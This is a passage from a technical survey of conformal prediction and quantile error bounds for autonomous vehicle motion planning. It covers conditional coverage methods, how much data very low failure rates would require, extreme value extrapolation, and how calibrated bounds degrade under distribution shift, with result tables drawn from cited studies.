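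The planner uses the bound to reject manoeuvres that could take the vehicle out of its lane. In one example, the vehicle had to change lanes at 50 km/h with badly degraded steering and about 0.75 metres of clearance on each side. With sideways acceleration limited to 4.5 m/s², the predicted bound was 0.87 metres, so the planner would reject the manoeuvre. With a limit of 4 m/s², the bound was 0.56 metres, which is acceptable.

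Choosing the groups was harder than calibrating them. The researchers looked for variables that make the outcome more uncertain, which aren't necessarily those that change it most. Curvature ranked first on two of their three measures. The third, a statistical test of whether the spread of the errors changes with a variable, scored a marker for simultaneous severe faults much higher (2,685) than curvature (370). They chose curvature because it gave the best results in repeated training. However, equal coverage on straight and curved lanes doesn't guarantee equal coverage for mild and severe faults, and the researchers don't report coverage by fault severity.

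The researchers also used the test runs to select their networks, keeping only those with overall coverage within one point of the target, so the overall figures are weak evidence. But the gap between groups under a single correction is too large for this selection to explain. All the data came from simulation, so coverage on a real vehicle is unknown.

### Groups that overlap

A wet junction at night belongs to three groups, each of which may need a different correction. Barber and colleagues suggest using the largest correction, which is safe but often gives more coverage than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead fits one correction that depends on all the groups together.

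They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α in every situation only if

average of f(x) × (hit − (1 − α)) = 0

for every function f, where "hit" is 1 if the bound covers the outcome and 0 otherwise. Requiring this only for f = 1 gives average coverage. If f is 1 at junctions and 0 elsewhere, the condition gives coverage at junctions. Other non-negative functions give coverage for a different mix of situations, such as one that counts each approach in proportion to the rainfall. Engineers choose d features, and the guarantee applies to every non-negative f that is a weighted sum of them.

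The method sets the correction by running quantile regression on the calibration scores, with the same d features as inputs. If the features are a constant and indicators for junctions, rain and darkness, it might learn a correction of −0.1 metres everywhere, plus 1.5 metres at junctions and 0.3 metres in rain. A junction in rain would then get a correction of 1.7 metres.

Ordinary quantile regression would cover too little, so Gibbs and colleagues apply full conformal inference to the scores, adding the new situation to the fit with a guessed score. At the minimum of the pinball loss, its derivative in the direction of each f is zero. Apart from examples that lie exactly on the fitted surface, this means that

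Σ f(xᵢ) × (hitᵢ − (1 − α)) = 0,

where the sum includes the new example. The fit treats the new example like all the others, so the same equation holds for it on average. If the only feature is a constant, the method reduces to standard conformal calibration.

For independent data, coverage in each group is at least 1 − α. If the scores are continuous, it exceeds 1 − α by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of cases in the group).

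With ten groups and 999 calibration approaches, coverage exceeds the target by at most 5 percentage points for a group with 20 per cent of cases. For a group with 2 per cent of cases the limit is 50 points, so the formula does not rule out an oversized error bound. With more features than calibration examples, the error bound is always infinite. As before, a randomized version gives exact coverage.

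Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on the crime data from earlier sections, with 650 communities for calibration. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage when weighting communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. The method reached this target under all four weightings, whereas standard calibration reached it only on average. The method also improved coverage in the tenth of communities where each group's share was highest, although it doesn't guarantee coverage there.

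For the remaining inputs, they used a more flexible function with a penalty on its complexity. With the penalty, coverage is no longer exact, but engineers can estimate the shortfall under any chosen weighting from the fit itself. Before a drive, for example, they could find out that coverage at roundabouts is likely to be 84 per cent.

The method requires extra computation for every new situation, although an efficient update avoids most of the refitting. A bigger difficulty, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), is that engineers usually don't know the right class of functions, and the stronger guarantee can enlarge the prediction sets, making them less useful. *SpeedCP* (2025) builds the class from a learned summary of the inputs. If the summary is inaccurate, the guarantee still holds for weightings of that summary, but the sets can be larger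 and coverage can be uneven across the true situations.

### Training the quantile model for even coverage

Another approach is to make the quantile model more accurate where accuracy affects coverage most. A bound that is 0.1 metres too low reduces coverage from 90 to 83 per cent on the straight road but only to 89 per cent at the junction, because far more errors lie close to the bound on the straight road.

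Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, show that the pinball loss doesn't fully account for this. If a bound is a small distance ε from the true quantile, and f is now the probability density of the scores at that quantile, then

- squared coverage error ≈ f² × ε²,
- excess pinball loss ≈ ½ × f × ε².

Multiplying the pinball loss by f makes the two proportional. Because f is unknown, Chen and Li estimate it from two neighbouring quantiles:

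weight = 2δ / (q(τ + δ) − q(τ − δ)).

With τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, the 0.88 and 0.92 quantiles are about 0.07 metres apart on the straight road and 0.46 metres apart at the junction. The weights are 0.58 and 0.087, so an error of a given size counts almost seven times as much on the straight road. The straight road gets the larger weight because the aim is equal coverage, and a junction bound can be off by more metres for the same loss of coverage.

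The method works on the scores of an existing forecaster and divides the calibration set into three parts. Chen and Li train a network with three outputs on the first part, fine-tune the middle quantile with the weighted loss on the second, and calibrate with a single constant on the third. They also limit extreme weights and mix in some of the ordinary loss, because two estimated quantiles that nearly coincide would produce a very large weight.

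They compared methods on eight datasets of roughly 10,000 to 70,000 examples, using a fifth of each for calibration. To measure unevenness, they grouped similar test examples into clusters and averaged the squared difference between each cluster's coverage and the 90 per cent target. The table gives the square roots of these averages, in percentage points. On this scale, the straight-road and junction example would score 10.

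| Dataset | Same margin everywhere | CQR | Pinball loss on scores | Density-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Diamond prices | 10.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gas turbine | 5.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Naval propulsion | 18.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Matrix multiplication times | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Superconductivity | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Video transcoding | 11.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
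| Wave energy | 11.1 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Of these four methods, the density-weighted loss gave the most even coverage on every dataset, though its gain on the bike data is small compared with the variation between repetitions. Most of the improvement over a fixed margin comes from using a quantile model. Training the three outputs without the weights did about as well as the ordinary pinball loss, so the weights account for the gain over that loss. Chen and Li report that the prediction sets stayed moderate in size.

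The weighted method needs more data than ordinary quantile regression because estimating the weights adds an error that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Ordinary quantile regression therefore has the better guaranteed rate of convergence in very large samples. The weighted method did better in tests with samples of realistic size, but a calibration set of a few hundred drives is much smaller than any of those samples.

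### Which assumptions buy which guarantee

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, put these methods into one framework. They show that the coverage error in a given situation is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the error in learning the score, the random error from a finite calibration set, and a mismatch that remains even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

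A fixed margin's coverage can vary widely between situations. In the example, a constant margin of 0.57 metres covers 90 per cent of errors on average, but 97 per cent on the straight road and 61 per cent at the junction. More calibration data wouldn't change this. If CQR's fitted quantiles approach the true ones, its coverage approaches the average in every situation, because a single correction then suits them all.

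The table gives their rates for coverage in individual situations, leaving out constants and logarithms. Localized calibration gives more weight to calibration examples near the present situation. The last column shows how much more calibration data it takes to halve the part of the error that depends on n.

| Method | Assumption | Coverage error | Data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | Fitted quantiles approach the true ones | Training error + n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
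| Localized calibration | Quantiles change smoothly with d inputs | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 128 times for 5 inputs |
| Conditional calibration (Gibbs and colleagues) | The d chosen features can represent the true quantile of the scores | (d/n)^(1/3) + error from unsuitable features | 8 times |

The rate for conditional calibration is an average over situations, while the other two apply to each situation. All three require independent data and further conditions, such as bounded scores. By contrast, coverage within groups chosen in advance needs no assumption about the shape of the quantiles.

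The training error of CQR, which looks like the least demanding method in the table, depends on how well the model has learned the quantiles. Quantiles are hardest to learn for rare events such as emergency stops. If the training data contain few of these events, a larger calibration set makes average coverage more precise but does not adapt the bound to them.

Min and colleagues also propose a way to choose between models that avoids the mistake of picking the one with the smallest bounds. They estimate how far each model's coverage departs from the target in each situation and choose the model with the smallest departure overall. By this criterion, a model with 90 per cent coverage on both straight roads and junctions would beat one with 95 per cent on straight roads and 70 per cent at junctions, even if the first model's average bound were larger.

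## How small a failure probability the data can support

Most of the experiments described so far aimed for 90 or 95 per cent coverage, which is far too low for a vehicle on public roads. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick calculate that a car's safety guarantee will fail about once every 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, if it has a 0.001 probability of failing in each ten-second plan. They estimate from US accident statistics that human drivers have a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per ten seconds, and argue that robots moving among people need 10⁻⁸ or less, about one failure in 32 years of non-stop driving. The lowest α they found in earlier planning papers was 0.001, and for quantile regression it was 0.05.

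A finite conformal bound requires at least 1/α − 1 exchangeable examples, which is about 100 million at α = 10⁻⁸.

If every ten-second stretch of driving counted as one example, a fleet could record 100 million examples in about 280,000 hours. But stretches from the same drive are related, and the guarantee would hold only on average across situations. A bound that is reliable in each situation needs enough data from each one.

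### The highway study

Cheng and colleagues estimated how much data such bounds need, using drone recordings of German highway traffic. They cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories. The models took the first two seconds of a car's trajectory and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars as input, and output bounds on where the car would go next.

The task was unrealistically easy. The training set contained close matches for the test trajectories, with similar surroundings and positions within 2 feet of each other for the first two seconds, so the models were never tested on an unfamiliar situation. The models were also given the lane each car was heading for.

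Their quantile tubes were each approximately the smallest convex region that contained a share 1 − α of the similar training trajectories, rather than a network trained with the pinball loss. For α above 0.1, the tubes' miss rates were much closer to the intended rates than those of Gaussian tubes. As α fell below 0.1, the quantile tubes quickly became inaccurate, because very few trajectories lay outside the tube to determine where its edge should be.

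The Gaussian tubes were plausible down to about α = 0.01 and highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians were no better at low α. The tubes also became impractically wide. Cars occasionally swerved, so a tube of five standard deviations spread into the neighbouring lanes and left other cars little room to drive alongside.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the smallest α at which the quantile tubes were still accurate. They counted tubes as accurate if the logarithm of the ratio between expected and observed misses was within 0.5 of zero. This allows the miss rate to be wrong by a factor of up to 1.6 if the logarithm is natural, or 3.2 if it is base ten, and they don't specify which. The smallest accurate α closely followed an inverse proportion to the amount of data (r² = 0.995), and the pattern was the same on different highways.

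Ten times as much data therefore supports an α ten times smaller. If this trend holds down to 10⁻⁸, that level would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. This is only a rough estimate, because 10⁻⁸ is far below the levels that could be tested.

### Whether another method could need less data

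Cheng and colleagues argue that no method can scale better than this. A tube classifies trajectories as inside or outside, and a theorem about classifiers implies that keeping the error below α requires a number of examples at least proportional to

(1/α) × ln(1/α) + V/α.

V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a model can separate examples. For a flexible model, the second term dominates, which matches the trend in the highway data.

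The theorem supports the dependence on 1/α, but the total amount of data needed also depends on V. A tube that can take many shapes has a large V. A single constant added to a finished bound, as in CQR, has V = 1, so calibrating it takes far less data. The trillions of kilometres are therefore needed to learn accurate tubes for individual situations, and average coverage at the same level requires much less data.

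A test on artificial data also suggests that the shape of the region matters. Cheng and colleagues drew a million training points and ten million test points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. The quantile regions were accurate down to α = 0.001 but not below. At α = 0.0001, about 100 training points lie outside the region. That would have been enough to set the miss rate to within about 10 per cent if the bound had applied to a single number, such as the distance from the centre, so much of the difficulty probably comes from fitting a whole outline to so few points.

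More data would eventually correct the quantile regions, but not a Gaussian fitted to non-Gaussian errors. In a similar test with uneven noise added to the Gaussian data, the fitted Gaussian missed about ten times as often as predicted at low α, and extra training data didn't help.

### Driverless mileage since 2021

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would need roughly 3,100 years to drive a trillion kilometres.

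Each car also records the vehicles around it. Even if every car tracked ten others at all times, collecting a trillion kilometres of their trajectories would take 310 years at the present rate, though the fleet is growing. City driving can't replace the highway data, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones.

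### A missed bound is not an accident

A missed bound usually leads to an accident only if the other car ends up in the ego vehicle's path, with no time left to avoid it. The rate of accidents caused by missed bounds is therefore

miss rate × share of misses that lead to an accident.

Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including crashes that other drivers caused. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, a million miles of driving contains 18 million ten-second stretches, so the rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ injury crashes per stretch. A planner whose bounds failed in one stretch in 1,000 would have the same rate if one in 27,000 of those failures led to an injury crash.

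A planner with a high miss rate can therefore still be safe, but proving that it is takes just as much data. To show that a planner with a miss rate of 0.001 causes accidents at a rate below 10⁻⁸, engineers have to show that fewer than one miss in 100,000 leads to an accident. For 95 per cent confidence, they need about 300,000 misses without an accident, which take 300 million stretches to collect. Counting accidents directly would require the same number of stretches. Simulating many variants of each recorded miss would reduce the amount of driving, but the result would then depend on the simulator.

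At 20 mph, 300 million stretches is about 17 million miles, and Waymo has driven 16 times as far. A large fleet can therefore measure its overall accident rate at this level, even though it can't learn equally reliable bounds for each situation. However, that rate applies to past software on the roads where it drove. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a system is ready.

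### Replanning and backup systems

Replanning corrects many forecast errors before they become dangerous. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared is 1 metre behind its forecast position after half a second and 16 metres behind after two seconds, so a planner that updates every half second can react while the error is still small. The highway study already allowed for this by counting only misses in the first two seconds, and its estimate was still trillions of kilometres.

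Replanning helps less if the forecaster repeats its mistake. A model that makes a wrong prediction for a pickup being towed backwards will probably make the same error half a second later.

Another option is to add a second safety system. If two systems each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 10⁻⁸. Each system then needs only about 10,000 examples for a finite conformal bound. Cheng and colleagues think independence may be a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour.

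Two forecasters trained on similar data are likely to mispredict the same unusual driver. If the second system also fails in 1 per cent of the cases where the first fails, the joint rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the target. An emergency brake that reacts to measured distances would share fewer failures with the planner, although both might use the same sensors.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest recorded error

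Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a dataset to estimate how likely even larger ones are. For most common distributions, the amount by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The shape is positive for heavy tails, zero for tails that shrink exponentially, and negative for tails that end at a maximum value. If a share p of the errors exceeds u, the bound for a smaller miss rate α is

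u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ × ln(p/α) when ξ = 0.

Suppose 5 per cent of forecast errors exceed 2 metres and σ is 0.5 metres. The table gives the resulting bounds in metres.

| Allowed miss rate | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 | 9.7 | 54.2 |

With 1,000 recorded errors, only 50 exceed the threshold, and the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.14. It would be barely possible to tell from these data which of the three columns applies, yet at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ the bound could be 4 metres or 54 metres.

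The method can be combined with quantile regression. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) notes that fitting extreme quantiles directly with the pinball loss can produce a large bias. Statisticians therefore fit a moderate quantile, such as 0.95, and train a second model on the errors above it to predict σ and ξ for each situation.

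*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) extrapolates the calibration scores in the same way. Because the estimated quantile can be too low, the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval for it. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples, the most cautious version reached the target coverage in nearly every setting down to α = 10⁻⁵, where ordinary conformal bounds would be infinite. With a neural network as the quantile model, it fell slightly short at 10⁻⁵ with the largest calibration set. With only 1,000 examples, the calculation ran into numerical problems in up to 85 per cent of repetitions at the lowest α.

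Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead, calibrating on ten years of data and testing on the next 38. They left out the data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially. The bounds met their targets at every level down to α = 10⁻⁴, but this is weak evidence at the lowest level, where the river should exceed a correct bound only 1.4 times in 38 years on average. If the true miss rate were twice as high and the days were independent, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at most one exceedance.

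No method can give a finite-sample guarantee beyond the range of the data without further assumptions. Fitting a tail to the data assumes that the rarest errors continue the pattern of the moderately large ones, which is doubtful in traffic. Ordinary variation in speed may explain most errors of 2 or 3 metres, while a one-in-a-million error may come from a driver who has fallen asleep. A set of 10,000 approaches has a 99 per cent chance of containing no such driver, in which case the fitted tail would not reflect these errors.

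The assumption is easier to defend for a machine's own motion, which engineers can test under controlled conditions. In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) train a network to bound the error of a learned motion model. They then divide further samples into batches and record the largest amount by which the error exceeds the bound in each batch. They use these maxima to estimate the largest possible excess at a chosen confidence level, and add this estimate to the bound everywhere.

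The guarantee requires bounded noise, independent samples and plans that stay inside a trusted region. A statistical test checks whether the fitted distribution matches the batch maxima, but it can't confirm the fit beyond them. The planner kept a simulated quadrotor, a real one and a wheeled robot safe in tests where planners that ignored model error were unsafe.

### Contracts instead of probabilities

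Cheng and colleagues propose treating human behaviour less as a random process and more as something that follows rules. They suggest an *assume-guarantee contract*, which commits each driver to certain behaviour as long as others keep to the contract. For example, a driver who appears to yield to a merging car must not then speed up and hit it. The planner could ignore movements that the contract forbids and use learned forecasts for the rest.

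This would shrink the regions to avoid, but the guarantee would hold only while everyone followed the contract. In the Cruise crash, a contract that ruled out going straight from the right-turn lane would have led the planner to the same wrong prediction.

Rule violations may be common enough to count. If drivers break a rule in one encounter in 100,000, ten million encounters would contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 per cent. Engineers would still need to find out how often a violation leads to a crash.

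## What happens to the bounds on new data

Online correction responds to misses whatever their cause, but the reliability of a bound calibrated in advance depends on how closely the new drives resemble the recorded ones. Familiar situations may occur in different proportions, or the forecast errors within a situation may change, and a new planner can cause both.

### A new mix of situations

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of cases, with two groups whose frequencies differ between the old and the new data. In the earlier example, the two groups can be straight roads and junctions. The calibrated bound covered 95 per cent of errors on straight roads and 70 per cent at junctions, which made up a fifth of the recorded cases. If the vehicle moves to a city centre where half of the cases are at junctions, average coverage drops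 from 90 per cent to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent, even though the other drivers behave exactly as before.

Coverage falls by the increase in the share of junctions times the gap in coverage between junctions and the rest of the data, or 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points. An exact conditional quantile has no gap, so its coverage stays at 90 per cent for any mix. Correcting junctions separately has almost the same effect, provided the mix within each group stays the same. For example, if most of the new junctions are roundabouts, coverage at junctions can still fall.

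### A change in the errors themselves

Suppose the size of the forecast error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.4 metres. The chance that an error exceeds q is e^(−q/0.4), so the 90 per cent bound is 0.4 × ln 10, or about 0.92 metres. If ice on the road then doubles the mean to 0.8 metres, the chance of exceeding this bound rises from 0.1 to √0.1, or about 0.316, and coverage falls to about 68 per cent. Even an exact conditional quantile would lose this coverage, because it is exact only for the distribution of errors before the road iced over.

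The miss rate of a stricter bound grows by a larger factor on new data. In this example, a miss rate of α becomes √α, so 1 per cent rises to 10 per cent, and one in 100 million rises to one in 10,000.

The model's inputs determine whether ice changes the mix of situations or the errors within each situation. If the inputs include the state of the road and the recordings include icy days, a hard winter changes only the mix, and the bound can widen without retraining. If the inputs leave out the road surface, the same winter changes the errors within every situation the model can distinguish. Adding the input doesn't help if the recordings contain no ice, because the model then has to extrapolate.

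### The overconfident forecaster

A bound that depends on the forecaster's reported spread can fail in a worse way, by shrinking on unfamiliar input when it should grow.

Suppose the error bound is βσ, where σ is the spread the forecaster outputs. If errors for familiar cars are exponentially distributed with mean σ, then β = 2.3 gives 90 per cent coverage. Now suppose the forecaster encounters a pickup truck being towed backwards. Its typical error for the truck is twice as large as for familiar cars, but it processes the truck as an ordinary vehicle on a steady course and outputs half the usual spread.

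| | Mean error (m) | Reported spread (m) | Bound (m) | Bound needed (m) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar car | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Towed pickup | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 44% |

A constant margin of 0.92 metres would have covered 68 per cent of such pickups, so the variable bound is worse here than the constant one it replaced. CQR doesn't prevent this, because it computes its correction from data on familiar cars. The bound was already right for those cars, so the correction is close to zero.

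Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, measured a milder case, in which the reported spread failed to grow instead of shrinking as the pickup's does. They simulated a point moving through areas of low friction, where its speed and controls carried it 30 per cent further per step than the motion model predicted. Where the model was accurate, its nominal 90 per cent regions contained about 90 per cent of the outcomes. In the low-friction areas they contained far fewer, and the share fell with each further step.

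The unfamiliarity term that Fan and colleagues added to their tubes targets this kind of failure, but it comes with no coverage guarantee.

### How far coverage can fall

There is a general limit on how much worse the bounds can perform on the new data. Let P be the distribution of the scores on the old data and Q their distribution on the new data. The *total variation distance* D between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

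Suppose calibration produces the correction c. A new approach stays within its bound exactly when its score is at most c. That is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most D. The argument works for every value of c, and therefore also on average over calibration sets, for which coverage under P is at least 1 − α. Coverage on the new data is then at least

1 − α − D,

provided the new approach is independent of the calibration set.

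When the exponential errors double, D is 0.25. The gap is widest at 0.55 metres, where 75 per cent of the old errors are smaller but only 50 per cent of the new ones are. The limit therefore guarantees 65 per cent coverage for the 90 per cent bound, close to the actual 68 per cent. For the move to the city, comparing the mixes of situations gives a distance of 0.3, so the limit guarantees only 60 per cent coverage, far below the actual 82.5 per cent.

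Comparing scores gives a tighter limit than comparing the raw data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the distance between scores is never larger than the distance between the raw data, and is often much smaller if the drift affects features that the model ignores. For example, if a city repaints all its buses, the new camera images may differ completely from the old ones while the forecast errors stay the same.

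The derivation uses only events of the form "the score is at most c", so the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, can replace D. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) notes that this distance is often much smaller than D. In one of its examples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit can guarantee 90 per cent coverage, while the total variation limit cannot, however strict the bound.

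Engineers rarely know either distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* says the total variation distance is impractical to estimate without the two densities, and proposes limits that need only unlabelled data from the new environment. Comparing the scores directly requires observed outcomes, and engineers with plenty of those can recalibrate instead.

### Weighting the calibration examples

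Most of the repairs for a shift accept any score, including CQR's, but researchers have mainly tested them with other error models.

If only the mix has changed, engineers can count each calibration example in proportion to how much more common its situation has become. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio as the weight:

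w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data.

In the move to the city, straight roads fall from 80 to 50 per cent of cases, so they get a weight of 0.625, while junctions rise from 20 to 50 per cent and get a weight of 2.5. The correction is the smallest score for which the examples with that score or lower make up at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new situation's weight, with its score treated as infinite, which plays the same role as using n + 1 instead of n in CQR.

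With the Gaussian errors of the earlier example, the weights add about 0.63 metres to both bounds. Average coverage returns to 90 per cent, but coverage is almost 100 per cent on straight roads and only 80 per cent at junctions.

Weighting also wastes data. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 80 straight-road approaches and 20 junction approaches, the effective sample size is 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the weighted correction is about as variable as an unweighted one from 64 approaches.

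Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated a constant-width interval on another quarter, and resampled the test data to shift the distribution of two of the five inputs. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and the table gives averages over 5,000 random splits.

| Test data | Calibration | Coverage |
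|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Known weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits when calibration used weights than when it didn't. With unweighted calibration on the effective number of examples, coverage varied by almost the same amount as with weights, so the rule of thumb for that number worked well here.

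To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. If it gives a situation a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. This requires only a record of the situations the vehicle met in the new environment, not their outcomes. Logistic regression and random forests gave the same average coverage, but the test favoured logistic regression because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes. The random forests sometimes put p at exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped p at 0.99. Even then, some of the intervals were much longer.

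Estimating a density ratio for camera images is very difficult because they have so many dimensions. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest looking for a simpler variable that explains the change. If only the share of night driving has changed, and night scenes look the same as before, the weights depend only on the time of day.

Wrong weights reduce coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. If the engineers expect junctions to make up 40 per cent of the city when the true share is 50 per cent, this limit is 10 percentage points. In the Gaussian example, the loss would be about 2.4 points.

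The effective number of examples can also be misleadingly high. Pournaderi considers a group that makes up 0.05 per cent of the old data and 1 per cent of the new. Roadworks might be such a group. Each of its examples gets a weight of about 21, and all the others get about 0.99. The rule of thumb gives an effective number of about 8,300 for 10,000 calibration examples. But a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use must hold even if the largest errors all occur at roadworks, where there are only about five examples. Pournaderi proves a guarantee equivalent to having about 1,900 examples. An older method, which discards examples at random until the rest match the new mix, keeps about 480.

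Reweighting the old data to match the new data assumes that the distribution of errors within each situation is unchanged and that the old data include every kind of situation in the new. If the old data include no icy roads, for example, reweighting can't correct the bounds for them.

When conditions drift for unknown reasons, there is no ratio to calculate, so Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance, for instance at 0.99^k for an example k steps old. If the examples are independent, coverage falls short by at most about twice the weighted average of their total variation distances from the new one. If this distance grows by 0.0001 with each step of age, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points with equal weights on the last 1,000 examples, and about 2 with the fading weights. However, the fading weights give the new example 1 per cent of the total weight, so a miss rate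 below 1 per cent would require an infinite bound.

On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while fixed weights kept coverage close to the target. Fixed weights also keep the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable, whereas likelihood-ratio weights lose it if they correct for a shift that didn't happen.

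### A stricter quantile for every shift up to a given size

If the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is at most D, engineers can also repair the bound by calibrating for a miss rate of α − D instead of α, with a small adjustment for the size of the calibration set. The bound then holds for every shift up to that size, including shifts that change the errors themselves.

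Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) apply this idea in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* to systems that predict during operation whether a robot will break a safety requirement. They note that earlier checks of this kind, some built on CQR, lose their guarantee when the robot's behaviour differs from the simulator's. Their version also works with other measures of distance, known as f-divergences. It needs only a limit on the shift between whole trajectories, because the shift between scores can't be larger.

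At the miss rates that matter for safety, the method works only for small values of D. For α = 5 per cent and D = 0.03, the planner needs a 98 per cent bound and at least 49 calibration examples, compared with 19 when D = 0. For D = 0.049, it needs a 99.9 per cent bound and at least 999 examples. At D = 0.05, the method gives no finite bound. Doubling the exponential errors gives D = 0.25, which is too large even for a 90 per cent target.

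Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) tested the method in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* with a network trained partly on the pinball loss. The network predicts a whole trajectory, and the score is the largest scaled error along it. The pinball loss fits one trainable number to the chosen quantile of these scores, while another term reduces the resulting margins. In a test without distribution shift, this training gave smaller regions than training on squared error. But every trajectory gets the same margins, so the experiment provides little evidence about quantiles that depend on the situation.

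They then increased the noise in two simulated systems, a quadcopter and an unstable oscillator. Coverage here is the share of scores within the calibrated limit.

| System | Target | Largest shift allowed for | Estimated shift | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, stricter quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 80% more noise variance | 80% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, 120% more noise variance | 70% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 49.6% | 80.5% |
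| Oscillator, 90% more noise variance | 77% | 0.225 | 0.21 | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The correction worked in every case but was always larger than necessary. For the oscillator, it required a 99.5 per cent bound and allowed for a 22.5-point drop in coverage, but the shift caused a drop of less than 4 points. The correction has to allow for the shift being greatest at the edge of the bound, whereas extra noise moves the middle of the score distribution most. The quadcopter's final regions contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the correction, because converting scores to regions added a lot of space.

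Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories to check that the shifts were as small as the method assumed. That is reasonable in a simulation, but an engineer with 300,000 real trajectories wouldn't need a correction for the gap between simulator and reality. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, acknowledge that the shift's size is often not known exactly. They treat it as a setting for making the check more cautious, so the stated probability holds only if the shift is no larger than guessed.

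### Calibrating locally in the new environment

Marques and Berenson collect calibration data in the new environment. Their method, LUCCa, starts from a motion model that predicts the next state as a Gaussian. It divides each error by the predicted spread, so errors get large scores when the model is overconfident. LUCCa then fits a decision tree to part of the data to divide the combinations of state and control into regions with similar scores, and uses the rest to set one scale factor for each region.

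If a Gaussian prediction for a single coordinate is correct, 90 per cent of errors fall within 1.645 standard deviations. If covering 90 per cent of the calibration errors in a slippery region takes 3.29, LUCCa doubles the predicted standard deviation there and leaves it unchanged on dry ground. LUCCa thus calibrates each group separately, using groups derived from the data.

The planning tests consisted of 30 runs in each of four simulated environments with slippery areas. The regions were meant to hold with 90 per cent probability.

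| Environment | Collisions, uncalibrated | Collisions, LUCCa |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30% | 0% |
| L-turn | 80% | 3% |
| Passage | 83% | 0% |
| U-turn | 40% | 0% |

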